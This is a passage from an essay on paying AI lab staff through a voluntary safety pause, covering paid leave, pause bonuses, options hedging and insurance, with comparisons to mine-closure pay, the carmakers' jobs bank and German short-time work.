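Staff who spend a year on full pay with nothing to do could easily advise a start-up or help a rival for a few hours a week. A ban on competing work would be hard to enforce, especially if the rival paid in future shares. Giving staff real work would probably prevent this better than monitoring their leave, because colleagues would notice if they were busy elsewhere.

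Giving staff real work during a pause creates a different problem, because researchers can relabel capability work as safety work. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that the two are hard to separate, since many methods that make a model safer also make it more capable. A team that spent the pause making a model follow complicated instructions more reliably could honestly call this safety work, and the company would end up with a better product. Researchers could also use small experiments to find better training methods, then apply them all when the pause ended.

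The lab should therefore decide in advance which projects can go ahead during a pause. The risk evaluators or the disinterested board could approve them, and the outside auditor could check how much computing power each one used. These checks won't catch a researcher who saves a good idea about training for later, and trying to would probably not be worthwhile.

Managers could also dismiss people just before a pause. If the example lab let 500 staff go a month before the pause, it would avoid $200 million in salaries for the year and cancel $1.5 billion in unvested shares at the old price. The promise should cover anyone dismissed without good cause in, say, the six months before a pause, and let their shares vest as though they had stayed. Companies often give senior staff similar protection when a buyer takes over. The six months should count back from the day work stops, so that managers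 gain nothing by delaying the announcement.

Some staff might enjoy being paid not to work and want the pause to continue. This shouldn't affect people like the example employee, who still loses $3.6 million, but it could affect someone who joined recently and has few shares. Risk evaluators shouldn't be able to take this leave, partly for this reason and partly because the lab needs them to judge whether the problem has been fixed.

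### Miners idled by safety orders

Section 111 of the US Mine Act, *Entitlement of miners to full compensation* in the U.S. Code, has much the same purpose. It requires operators to pay miners when a government safety order closes a mine. Miners get their regular pay for the rest of the shift, and those on the next shift get up to four hours' pay if the mine is still shut. If the order followed a breach of health or safety standards, they can receive up to a week's pay once the order is final.

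Two details would be worth copying. The operator owes pay for the first shift even if a review later overturns the order, so miners don't lose that pay because an inspector was too cautious. An operator that defies an order also owes double pay to the miners who worked through it. A similar rule at a lab would give staff a reason to report secret training during a pause, because they would have to reveal it to claim the extra pay.

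In *UMWA v. Eastern Assoc. Coal* (1981), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, quoting a federal appeals court, said that the pay "encourages miners to report dangerous conditions" and makes it easier for inspectors to issue closure orders. A lab would similarly want its evaluators to report dangers and its executives to find it easier to order a pause. The commission offered no data on whether the pay leads miners to report more hazards, and the sums are small.

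The case shows how a narrow trigger for pay can leave people unpaid. After a miner died at about 1:30 in the morning, the night shift left under a union agreement that called for a 24-hour unpaid memorial period. An inspector formally closed the mine at 6:19. The union claimed less than six hours' pay per miner across two shifts, but the commission refused because the closure order hadn't caused the miners to stop work. It did not rule out payment where miners stop because of an emergency and the order comes later.

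A similar dispute arose over high methane levels at Island Creek's VP 8 mine. A judge refused the miners' claim and their union appealed, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. The operator had withdrawn the miners before an inspector issued the order, according to a machine-written summary in Ezel's *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket VA 99-79-C*. A lab should start its protection on the day work stops for safety reasons, even if nobody has formally declared a pause, so that staff have no reason to keep working until the declaration.

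### The carmakers' jobs bank

In the mid-1980s, the big American carmakers made a far more generous promise, a "jobs bank" that kept paying workers whose jobs had disappeared. It began as a way to get the United Auto Workers union to accept robots on the assembly line, according to The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice*. The companies were paying for workers' consent to a change that threatened their jobs, as a lab would be if it kept paying staff during a pause.

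Laid-off auto workers received up to 95% of their salaries (Associated Press, *UAW to renegotiate labor terms with Big Three automakers*, 2008). Even if a plant closed, the company had to keep them on the payroll until it found them another suitable position (Congressional Research Service, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturing Employment*). Some did community service, while others watched videos and played cards (Langfitt, *Future Uncertain for Auto Workers' Safety Net*, 2006).

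By then General Motors (GM) had more than 5,000 workers in the programme. Its chief executive put the cost at $400 million a year, or about $80,000 per worker. Assembly Magazine cites a newspaper estimate of up to $800 million. *Big 3 seek to shut jobs bank*, a news report reposted on a motoring forum, gives annual pay of $70,000 to $85,000. That is consistent with the $400 million figure, so the $800 million estimate may include health care and pensions.

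The carmakers had expected people to stay in the job bank only briefly, but some stayed for 15 years. GM was shrinking, so there were few jobs to return to. Its union membership fell from 464,000 in 1985 to 111,000 by the end of 2004, according to figures quoted in *Unraveling The UAW Job Bank* (Niedermeyer, 2008). In 2007 the union agreed to limit stays to about two years and to restrict how many job offers a worker could refuse.

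GM and Chrysler had to end the programme in early 2009 as a condition of federal loans. GM's remaining 1,600 participants then received about 72% of their pay, usually for about 48 weeks, funded by state unemployment benefits and company subsidies, according to CBS News' *GM To Cut Controversial "Jobs Bank"*. A lab that ran short of money during a pause could face similar demands from lenders. Setting the money aside beforehand, in an account that lenders can't claim, would make the promise more credible.

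The jobs bank also changed how the companies behaved. According to the reposted report, the theory was that carmakers would find work for idle workers if they had to pay them anyway. The Congressional Research Service found that carmakers kept up production even when they had to sell cars at a loss. Executives paying hundreds of idle researchers would feel some of the same pressure to restart training. Setting the money aside in advance would also weaken that pressure, because ending the pause early would save the company less.

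### German short-time work

Germany provides better evidence on whether paying idle staff keeps them. Under its short-time work scheme, a company cuts employees' hours and the state usually replaces 60% of their lost pay, or 67% for people with children, for up to 12 months (Kagerl, 2024, *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*). At the height of the pandemic's first wave, about 6 million of 33 million eligible employees were on the scheme. In a survey of 2,000 workplaces, 85% agreed that it helps to keep employees who would be hard to replace, and 75% said it eased their finances.

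The scheme cost about €22.1 billion in 2020. Kagerl roughly calculates that it saved up to 500,000 of the 8.75 million jobs it supported that year. A study reported in IamExpat's *Study* puts the number saved at as many as 2.2 million. *The effectiveness of job-retention schemes* (Aiyar and Dao, 2021) estimates that unemployment would have risen by a further three percentage points without the scheme's expansion. Based on the two job counts, the state spent about €10,000 to €44,000 for each job saved. Even on the higher count, most of the supported jobs would have survived anyway. A lab that protected all its staff would also be paying mostly for people who weren't going to leave or lose their jobs.

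The period after benefits ran out matters more for a pause. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) found that departures rose sharply once a company exhausted its benefits, and that most of the leavers went to other employers. Kagerl similarly found that companies on the scheme lost fewer people while it lasted and more afterwards, mainly through resignations. Brinkmann and colleagues treat this as evidence that the scheme mostly delayed job moves. For a lab, delaying moves to a rival until the pause is over would be a success.

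Longer support didn't clearly keep more people. In 2012 Germany doubled the maximum length of support from six to 12 months. A year later, employees at companies that got the extension were 2.8 percentage points more likely to still be with the same employer, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect. Pay alone would probably hold AI researchers less well, because German workers change jobs less often than Americans and few of them had competitors offering to replace millions of dollars in shares.

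The German evidence suggests that a lab shouldn't guarantee pay for a fixed 12 months when the pause might last 15, because many people could leave in month 12. Paying staff until a month or two after work resumes would be safer. But the carmakers' experience is a good reason to set a limit, perhaps two years, after which the lab would have to find people permanent roles or let them go with their remaining shares.

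## Paying staff a bonus when a pause happens

Staff who keep their jobs, salaries and vesting through a pause can still lose a lot of money if the share price falls. The most direct remedy is a bonus that the lab promises in advance and owes only if it pauses.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for a pause bonus. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* wanted labs to pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the work stopped, and another suggested that labs buy back shares from their staff. Both ideas would remove the loss before a pause. Tyre, in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, would only warn new staff about the loss. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* instead explores whether researchers might pledge to pause at their own risk. Without a detailed proposal, the best guides to how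 a pause bonus would work are the economics of incentives and the record of safety bonuses in other industries.

### How big the bonus should be

A bonus B makes an employee financially indifferent to a pause when it equals the pause loss L. For the example employee who keeps vesting, B is $3.6 million. Paying that bonus would cost $1.08 billion for the risk evaluators or $18 billion for all staff. The bonus should be smaller if another scheme already covers part of the loss. For example, if the lab has topped up the employee's unvested shares, B falls to $2.4 million.

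These amounts are before tax. The top US federal rate is 37% on a bonus but about 20% on gains from shares held for more than a year. If nearly all of the employee's $6 million in vested shares is untaxed gain, they would need a bonus of about $4.2 million to be as well off after tax.

### Why a fixed sum rewards false alarms

The simplest promise is a flat $3.6 million bonus, but it matches the employee's loss only if the price falls by exactly 40%. If the price falls 10%, the employee loses $0.9 million and ends up $2.7 million ahead. If it falls 70%, the employee loses $6.3 million and ends up $2.7 million behind.

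An evaluator can often guess what kind of pause is likely. Suppose they expect a short delay to lower the share price by 10%, and think that recommending it would raise the chance of a pause by 25 percentage points. The recommendation is then worth $675,000 to them on average, more than a year and a half's salary. The same evaluator would lose money by recommending a long pause if they expected it to lower the price by 70%. A fixed bonus therefore encourages needless short delays and discourages long pauses, which the most dangerous models probably require.

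Few evaluators would invent a danger, but the experiments on auditors and on the motorcycle lawsuit suggest that an evaluator who stood to gain $2.7 million from a pause could easily read ambiguous test results as alarming.

A flat sum also doesn't vary with how much stock each person holds. A recent hire with $3 million in unvested shares would lose $1.2 million in a 40% fall and end up $2.4 million better off after the bonus. Someone with $44 million, the average at Anthropic's listing, would end up $14 million worse off. Setting the bonus at 40% of each person's holding would solve this problem, but the lab would still pay $18 billion if the shares fell only 10% and its staff lost $4.5 billion.

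### Linking the bonus to the share price

The lab could wait to see how far the price falls and pay each employee that percentage of their holding, instead of fixing the sum in advance. The example employee would receive $0.9 million after a 10% fall and $6.3 million after a 70% fall.

But share prices fall for many reasons. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributes the wider slump around Anthropic's listing to doubts about the returns on AI spending, possible political obstacles to building data centres, and leadership turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. It doesn't mention a pause. If the example lab had paused on the day Anthropic listed, and its shares had then fallen 34%, as Anthropic's did, it would have owed each employee about $3 million, or about $15 billion in total, even if the pause had done no damage.

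Price-linked pay can also reward false alarms. Suppose a pause has no effect on the share price, which is equally likely to rise or fall by a third over the next year for other reasons. Without a pause, the employee is equally likely to gain or lose $3 million. If the lab pauses, they keep any gain and the lab makes up any loss, so the pause is worth $1.5 million to them on average.

The lab could subtract the movement of similar companies' shares and pay only for any further fall. But few companies resemble an AI lab, and the shares of those that do also move on unrelated news. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* reports that on 23 November Nvidia's shares rose nearly 30% after it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, while Anthropic's fell 1.4%. If Nvidia had made up a fifth of the comparison group, its rise alone would have lifted the group by about 6%.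 The formula would have counted that as part of Anthropic's loss and added roughly $540,000 to the example employee's bonus. A pause could also distort the comparison by raising rivals' shares and lowering those of chip suppliers.

A private lab has no daily share price, and the price in its last tender offer may be badly out of date. Suppose Anthropic had still been private in November and had used April's $25.91 as its starting point. If a pause had lowered the true value of a share from $83 to $49.80, staff would have received no bonus, because $49.80 is still above the starting point.

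Staff could also claim for losses they avoided by selling early. An employee might sell $6 million of vested shares after they fall 10%, then claim for the full 40% fall and come out $1.8 million ahead. The lab should therefore settle the loss on each share when the employee sells it.

### Paying somewhat less than the loss

The lab could make it harder to profit from a pause by covering only part of the measured fall in price, up to a fixed maximum. The table compares a flat sum, full price-linked pay, and a bonus that covers 75% of the fall, up to $2.7 million. It shows how much better or worse off each would leave the example employee, assuming the pause caused the whole price change.

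| Change in share price | Flat $3.6m | Full price-linked pay | 75% of the fall, up to $2.7m |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16% | +$5.0m | +$1.4m | +$1.4m |
| 0% | +$3.6m | none | none |
| −10% | +$2.7m | none | −$0.2m |
| −40% | none | none | −$0.9m |
| −70% | −$2.7m | none | −$3.6m |

Under the capped bonus, an employee never gains from a fall in the share price. The most the lab can owe is $810 million for the evaluators, or $13.5 billion for all staff. Full price-linked pay is limited only by the shares' whole value, and a 70% fall would cost the lab $31.5 billion.

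Even with a cap, staff would be paid for price falls that the pause didn't cause. In the earlier example of a price equally likely to rise or fall by a third, a harmless pause would still be worth about $1.1 million on average.

The cap also leaves evaluators with some reason to oppose a pause. After a 40% fall they would be $0.9 million worse off, a quarter of the original loss, and their bias may not shrink in proportion. Cash pay looks better for evaluators because it avoids the measurement problem. The bonus mainly has to keep other technical staff from leaving, so partial cover may be enough for them. The lab should pay it after work resumes, and only to people who stayed or were dismissed without good cause. Otherwise staff could collect the money and leave for a rival.

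### Why paying for one result distorts the rest

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why paying for one measurable result can be worse than paying a flat wage. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can easily measure whether the work is finished on time, but not how courteous or careful the builder is. For a flat fee, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide that time however the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, the builder puts all their effort into speed, because nothing else earns extra. If the job is worthless without care, the flat fee is better, even when the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

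They also solve a more general case with one measurable task and one that nobody can measure. Whether to pay extra for the measurable task depends on the sign of

B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of an extra unit of the measurable task, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of the unmeasurable task, and k is how much of the unmeasurable task each extra unit of measurable work displaces. If k is 1 and B₂ is larger than B₁, the result is negative, and the employer shouldn't pay extra for the measurable task.

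It is easy to measure whether the company paused, but nobody can measure well how carefully an evaluator judged. The evaluator's reward for a pause is B − L, the bonus minus the loss on their shares. With shares and no bonus, that is −$3.6 million, so the company is in effect already paying the evaluator to avoid a pause. A bonus of $3.6 million brings the reward to zero, which is equivalent to the builder's flat fee. A larger bonus would reward the evaluator for finding danger.

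Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is about how people divide their effort, whereas an evaluator could work just as hard but read the evidence differently. But the same incentives can also lead people to manipulate results. They mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

Some bonuses for evaluators may still make sense. The researchers in Gujarat were able to pay pollution auditors partly for accuracy because they rechecked the auditors' readings. Holmström and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A lab could similarly offer accuracy bonuses to people who run standard tests that someone else can repeat, and pay a flat wage to those who judge what the results mean. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work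 moved from a narrow focus on performance pay towards jobs with several tasks and incentives other than money.

US financial regulators may be a closer comparison to risk evaluators. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026) study 32,000 of them, using the staggered introduction of performance pay as a natural experiment. They warn that such pay may increase effort but also distort incentives.

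### What injury-free bonuses do to reporting

Some employers pay a bonus if nobody reports an injury for a set period. Equity gives AI lab staff a similar incentive, since they do better financially if nobody reports a danger serious enough to stop work. If injury-free bonuses make workers hide injuries, that would support paying lab staff a bonus when a pause happens, to offset their loss on equity.

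Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, anonymously surveyed 1,020 apprentices (85% of those approached) at three training schools. Fewer than half said workers on their current site reported injuries all or most of the time. The figure was 24% on sites that disciplined injured workers, compared with 48% on other sites.

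In a survey of apprentices, injury reporting was more common on sites that rewarded workers for avoiding injuries, the opposite of what you'd expect if such rewards discouraged reporting. Where employers offered individual rewards, 56% of apprentices said workers usually reported injuries, compared with 45% elsewhere. The result for crew-wide rewards was similar, and rewards for supervisors made no difference. These results don't show that rewards encourage reporting, since companies that offer them may also run safer sites. The survey also relied on apprentices' impressions of what their colleagues did.

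One carpenter thought prizes made people try harder to be safe, while another described crews hiding injuries to get a bonus after 100 days. A third said some workers might report injuries "that are nonexistent for monetary gain", much as a pause bonus could lead lab staff to raise false alarms.

Some evidence from farming suggests that incentives can lead people to hide injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a study by Rautiainen and colleagues of farmers whose insurance premiums gave them a reason to avoid claims. Claims fell overall, but not for injuries that kept someone off work for 30 days or more. This fits with farmers leaving minor injuries unreported, because serious ones are hard to hide. The review also cites a transport company where an incentive for workers had an effect. It concludes, from limited evidence, that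 incentives have little to moderate effect on accidents.

In March 2012 the US workplace safety agency warned that disqualifying a worker or their whole crew from a bonus after an injury report could be unlawful discrimination, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Testing a Better Recognition Tool* (2013).

Punishment seems to affect reporting more clearly than bonuses do. Among the 150 carpenters who knew of colleagues putting work injuries on their private health insurance, 64% cited fear of disapproval or being laid off as a reason, and 37% cited discipline or lost prizes. A lab should therefore protect people who raise alarms from dismissal before it spends $1 billion on pause bonuses. None of these studies tested paying people to report a danger, so they offer little evidence of how many false alarms a pause bonus would cause.

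### Windfall equity

A participant in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal, suggested replacing ordinary shares with "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was "safely, massively improving the world".

The words "or the world" matter because if the payout depended on the employee's own company succeeding, a pause that let a rival succeed first would still cost them money. If it depended on anyone succeeding, one company's pause would cost them much less, and might even help them. But each person would then have only a tiny influence on the outcome. Someone with a $9 million claim who raised the world's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would gain $900 on average.

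Someone would also have to decide whether AI had turned out well. Company executives would be a poor choice, particularly if they held windfall equity themselves. An outside panel with no stake could apply written criteria on a fixed date, say 15 years from now, but a dangerous system might behave well for that long. Staff waiting for their money would also have a reason not to report near misses, much like carpenters waiting for their 100-day bonus.

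Many people wouldn't value such a distant payment very highly. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $9 million in 15 years is worth about $2.2 million today. The lab would also need to put the money in a trust that invested outside the company, since the world might succeed after the company had failed.

Another participant proposed paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right and then giving them a huge prize. Someone replied that this would exclude good evaluators without other income and make the rest easier to pressure. A warning would also be hard to prove right if the company acted on it, because the harm might never happen.

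### Where the money would come from

A lab would have to pay a pause bonus when it could least afford to. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. After a 12-month halt to new releases, Anthropic would have no models that new. The same article cites an estimate that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A lab that paused alone for a year might therefore be selling models that customers could match elsewhere for very little.

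Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during a pause. thezvi notes that it owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, close to its annualized third-quarter revenue. Covering a 40% fall from the listing price for all staff except the founders would cost another $93 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised a further $93.5 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders.

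A commenter on the post about employee incentives objected that a pausing lab is already giving up its lead, so it would be "risky and ultimately defeatist" to spend its savings on paying people not to build. The objection is strongest against paying the bonus to all staff. With the cap, paying it only to the evaluators would cost the example lab at most $810 million.

#### If the lab fails

If the lab went bankrupt without having set money aside for the bonus, employees would have to claim it alongside the lab's other creditors. US bankruptcy law gives priority to wages earned in the 180 days before the filing, but only up to $17,150 per person. Even if the bonus counted as wages, nearly all of it would be ordinary unsecured debt, as the cloud suppliers' claims probably would be. If ordinary unsecured creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, the example employee would recover about $730,000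 of the $3.6 million.

Price-linked pay could leave staff even worse off if the lab goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy courts can rank claims tied to a company's own shares below those of ordinary creditors. They did this to Lehman Brothers employees who claimed compensation for stock units that hadn't yet turned into shares. A court might treat a bonus based on the share price the same way, and staff would then probably get nothing.

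The lab could set money aside beforehand, but how much this protects staff depends on who controls it:

- A reserve in the lab's own accounts shows that the lab has planned for the cost. But executives can still spend it, and creditors can claim it.
- A "rabbi trust" keeps the money away from executives but lets creditors claim it if the lab becomes insolvent. Companies often use one for executives' deferred pay.
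- An escrow account or trust beyond creditors' reach gives the best protection. Staff might owe tax before receiving any money, though, so the lab would need tax advice. It should fund the account while it is healthy, because a bankruptcy court can reverse some transfers made shortly before a failure.

The trustee or escrow agent should pay the bonus once the outside auditor confirms the pause, without needing executives' permission. An insurer could also cover the cost.

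Holding money in reserve has a cost. thezvi says Anthropic's junior debt seems to trade at a yield of around 8.5%. If the example lab borrowed at that rate and earned 4% on the reserve, setting aside $810 million would cost about $36 million a year, and a $13.5 billion reserve for all staff would cost about $610 million a year.

Setting money aside doesn't by itself make executives more willing to pause, because if unused money eventually returns to the lab, the lab still saves $13.5 billion by not pausing. The lab could commit to giving any unused money to charity after a fixed number of years, so that avoiding a pause would save it nothing. Shareholders might accept this for a reserve that covers only evaluators, but they seem unlikely to accept it for one that covers all staff.

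### How investors might respond

Investors would lose money in a pause and then pay to protect staff from the same loss. They might accept this if they thought losing the technical team would cost them more. If they put the chance of a 12-month pause at 5% a year, an $18 billion promise would cost them about $900 million a year on average, compared with the $5 billion in shares that the example lab already gives its staff each year.

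A price-linked bonus would also push the share price down further, because investors would allow for the money the company owed. If the pause alone would lower the price by d₀, and covered staff hold a fraction s of the company, the total fall is

d = d₀ / (1 − s)

At the listing price, Anthropic's staff held about 15% of the company, based on the fully diluted valuation that The Korea Times reports. If the company paid all of them a bonus that fully covered their losses from a fall in the share price, the cost would push the price down further. A 40% fall would become a 47% fall, and the bill would rise from $93 billion to about $109 billion. Covering only 300 evaluators with average holdings would add less than half a percentage point to the fall.

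If a company promised such a bonus, lenders might demand higher interest or forbid large payments to staff until it repaid its loans. Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade. Shareholders could argue that the bonus was a gift to staff at shareholders' expense, though directors could defend a modest one as a way to keep people the company would need after the pause.

Anthropic's directors would have a further defence because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Since the co-founders control most shareholder votes, outside investors who disliked the bonus could do little except sell their shares.

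## Insuring or hedging staff against a pause

A lab that promises its staff a pause bonus may have to pay it while its revenue is falling. Someone outside the lab could bear the loss instead. Staff could hedge their shares with options, the lab could buy insurance, several labs could set up a shared insurance pool, or staff could buy prediction-market contracts that pay out if the lab pauses.

### Puts and collars

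A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose the example lab's shares trade at $100, so the example employee's $6 million in vested stock is 60,000 shares. If the employee buys one-year puts on all of them, with a sale price of $100, and a pause cuts the share price to $60, they can still sell every share for $100. The puts are then worth $2.4 million, the same amount the vested shares have lost.

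Put options are an expensive way to insure staff against a pause. Anthropic's options began trading on 23 November 2026, at prices that implied moves of about 6% a day, according to CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record*. If the example lab's shares were that volatile for a whole year, a one-year put would cost about $34 per share under the standard Black-Scholes formula, with interest rates at 4%. The employee would pay $2 million to avoid a loss of $2.4 million. With volatility a third lower, the puts would still cost about $1.3 million, and the employee would have to pay again the next year. Most of the money would buy protection against falls unrelated to a pause. If a pause had a 10% chance of happening each year and would lose the employee $2.4 million, the expected loss would be only $240,000 a year.

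A collar is cheaper because the employee gives up some possible gains. They buy a put that lets them sell their shares at $80, and they sell someone else the right to buy those shares at about $170. On the same assumptions, the money from selling that right pays for the put, so the collar costs nothing upfront. The employee bears the first 20% of any fall and gives up any rise beyond about 70%.

| Change in share price after a year | No hedge | Put at $100 | Collar from $80 to $170 |
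|---|---|---|---|
| −70% | −$4.2m | −$2.0m | −$1.2m |
| −40% | −$2.4m | −$2.0m | −$1.2m |
| 0% | none | −$2.0m | none |
| +16% | +$1.0m | −$1.1m | +$1.0m |
| +220% | +$13.2m | +$11.2m | +$4.2m |

The last row matches Anthropic's rise between its April 2026 tender offer and its listing. A collar would have cost this employee $9 million in that case, so staff who believe in the company probably wouldn't want one.

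Puts and collars pay out on any large enough fall in the share price, whatever causes it. Anthropic's shares slumped in their first week of trading, though no pause was expected, and eight of the ten largest US listings were trading below their offer price on 18 November, according to an analyst's count reported by Gulf News. Covering every such fall makes the protection expensive, but it doesn't harm an evaluator's judgement, since the protection also covers a fall caused by a pause.

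The opposite mismatch, in which a pause causes a loss that the puts don't cover, is more serious. Suppose the employee buys puts with a $100 strike price, the shares double to $200, and a pause then cuts them to $120. The employee loses $4.8 million from the pause, and the puts pay nothing. To stay protected, they would have to keep buying new puts with higher strike prices as the shares rose.

### What a listing changes

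Hedging private shares is close to impossible. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that any transfer of its stock, or of any interest in it, was void without the board's approval. Most start-ups require approval for transfers of common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also said forward contracts on its shares, which fix a price now for a later sale, might have no value. *Hypercall launches 24/7 Anthropic-linked options market* (Lai, 2026) reports that the crypto platform Hypercall began offering put options linked to Anthropic ten days before the listing, but someone protecting $6 million would have had to trust the platform to pay.

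After the listing, traders exchanged about 500,000 Anthropic option contracts by mid-afternoon on the first day. Half were puts, and the other half were calls, which are rights to buy. A standard US contract covers 100 shares, so the example employee would need 600 puts, which such a market could easily absorb. All 5,000 employees of the example lab would need 3 million, about 12 times the number of puts traded by mid-afternoon.

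Staff shouldn't hedge unvested shares. An employee who hedged with put options and was then dismissed would lose the shares but keep the options, and would then gain from any fall in the share price.

### Why employers restrict hedging

Employers pay staff in shares so that they gain and lose along with other shareholders, and a hedge partly undoes this. The US Congress addressed hedging in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the legislative history quoted in Cooley's *SEC Adopts Final Hedging Disclosure Rules* (2019), Congress wanted shareholders to know whether executives could use hedges to get paid "even in the case that their firm does not perform".

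The resulting rule requires a listed company to describe its policies on hedging by employees and directors when it asks shareholders to elect the board. Foreign private issuers are exempt, according to the SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors*. The rule covers both written and unwritten practices, and the instruments it names include collars and equity swaps, according to Securities Law Blog. A company with no policy must say so or state that hedging is generally permitted, according to McDermott Will & Emery. Because the rule doesn't ban hedging, a listed US lab could let its risk evaluators hedge as long as it told shareholders.

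Many companies restrict hedging by insiders. In *Survey Results*, a 2009 poll on insider trading policies, 37% of 90 respondents said their company barred insiders from hedges such as collars, and 46% said it barred puts and calls.

Executives often prefer hedging to selling because it can defer capital gains tax, avoids sending investors a bad signal and gets around limits on sales, according to a research summary in the CFA Institute's *The Ethics of Hedging by Executives* (2013). Lab staff might want to hedge for the same reasons. Hedging also lets a cautious employee keep the votes attached to their shares.

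Studies of insiders who hedged give employers some reason for concern. *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, 2001) found that the insiders who used collars and swaps were mostly high-ranking, and that these instruments cut their effective ownership by about 25% on average. If evaluators hedged to the same extent, they would still bear most of the pause loss. *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015) found that insiders' use of collars and forwards was more consistent with strategic timing than with the reasons a board might have for allowing them.

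Timing is a greater worry for an evaluator, because buying puts just before recommending a pause would look as much like insider trading as selling shares would. Mint reports that many Anthropic staff must wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum, between setting up a preset selling plan and selling. Under US securities rules, an employee who hedges shares already in such a plan can lose the plan's legal protection.

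Exchange funds may suit evaluators better. Several people put in shares from different companies, and each receives a stake in the combined pool. The 2015 study found that insiders used these funds mainly to diversify. Members usually have to stay in for about seven years to keep the tax advantage, which makes the funds a poor way to exploit a test result. Evaluators who can sell their shares and pay the tax don't need any of these instruments.

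### Insurance bought by the lab

A lab could instead pay an insurer a yearly premium to cover its staff's pause losses. A simple formula for the premium is

premium = p × L × (1 + m)

where p is the chance of a pause in the next year, L is the pause loss, and m is the insurer's margin for costs, profit and uncertainty. For the example employee, a 10% chance and a 30% margin give

0.10 × $3.6 million × 1.3 = $468,000 a year

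Covering the 300 evaluators would cost $140 million a year, and covering all 5,000 staff would cost $2.34 billion. If the chance of a pause were 5%, each figure would be half as large.

On average the insurer would pay back $108 million of the $140 million annual premium for the evaluators, so insuring them would cost a net of about $32 million a year. Holding $1.08 billion in reserve would cost about $49 million a year if the lab borrowed the money at 8.5% and earned 4% on it. Insurance could therefore be cheaper, but the premium assumes the insurer adds only a 30% margin, which is optimistic for a risk with hardly any history to price it from.

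Insurance also gives the lab less financial reason to avoid a pause than a bonus it funds itself. Once the lab has paid the premium, it doesn't save money on staff compensation by deciding not to pause, though executives might still want to avoid a claim if they feared it would raise later premiums.

#### The lab decides whether the event happens

Companies normally insure against interruptions they didn't choose. Airlines, for example, routinely carried business-interruption cover for bad weather, strikes and other unforeseen events, according to Dollars & Sense's *September 11 and the Restructuring of the Airline Industry*. A voluntary pause is the policyholder's own decision, and under California's Insurance Code an insurer isn't liable for a loss the insured wilfully causes. A lab there would therefore need legal advice on whether it could enforce a policy covering a pause.

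Product recall insurance is a more hopeful comparison because it can pay a company that withdraws its own product, though generally only if the product was likely to injure someone. A pause policy could similarly require the outside auditor to find that the model posed a serious danger. That would be much harder to show for an untrained model than for contaminated food, and staff would get no payout if a cautious pause turned out to be unnecessary.

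The insurer would also have a financial stake in whether the lab pauses. To avoid a $1.08 billion claim, it might press the lab to improve its security and testing, which could make a pause less likely to be needed. But it might also argue against pausing a dangerous model. The policy could let the insurer inspect the lab's safeguards but should give it no say in whether the lab pauses.

#### The lab knows the odds better

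Suppose one lab has a 2% chance of pausing next year and another has an 18% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge both for the average risk, 10%. The lower-risk lab would probably decline to pay $468,000 per employee for cover worth $72,000. The insurer would then have only the other lab to cover and would need to charge it $842,000 per employee.

An insurer could reduce this problem by selling cover for several years at a time and refusing claims in the first six months. It could also ask for the training and release schedule that the lab gives its auditor. The lab's executives would still know their own willingness to pause far better than any insurer would.

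#### Several labs may pause at once

Insurers rely on most of their customers not claiming in the same year, but AI labs could easily claim at the same time, because one lab's pause could depend on the others pausing too. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

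An insurer covering all staff at five labs like the example lab would collect $11.7 billion a year and could owe $90 billion at once. In 2002, the reinsurer Swiss Re estimated business-interruption claims from the September 11 attacks at $3.5 billion to $7 billion across all industries, Dollars & Sense reports. Covering only the evaluators at all five labs would cut the maximum payout to $5.4 billion, which seems much more manageable. Share prices might also fall less if all five labs paused together than if one paused alone.

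### The airlines' Mutual Aid Pact

Labs could compensate each other's staff directly, without an insurer. US airlines had a similar arrangement for 20 years. In 1958 six of them, including American, United and Pan American, formed the Mutual Aid Pact, under which members compensated any airline shut down by a strike. Time called it the first agreement of its kind in US industry.

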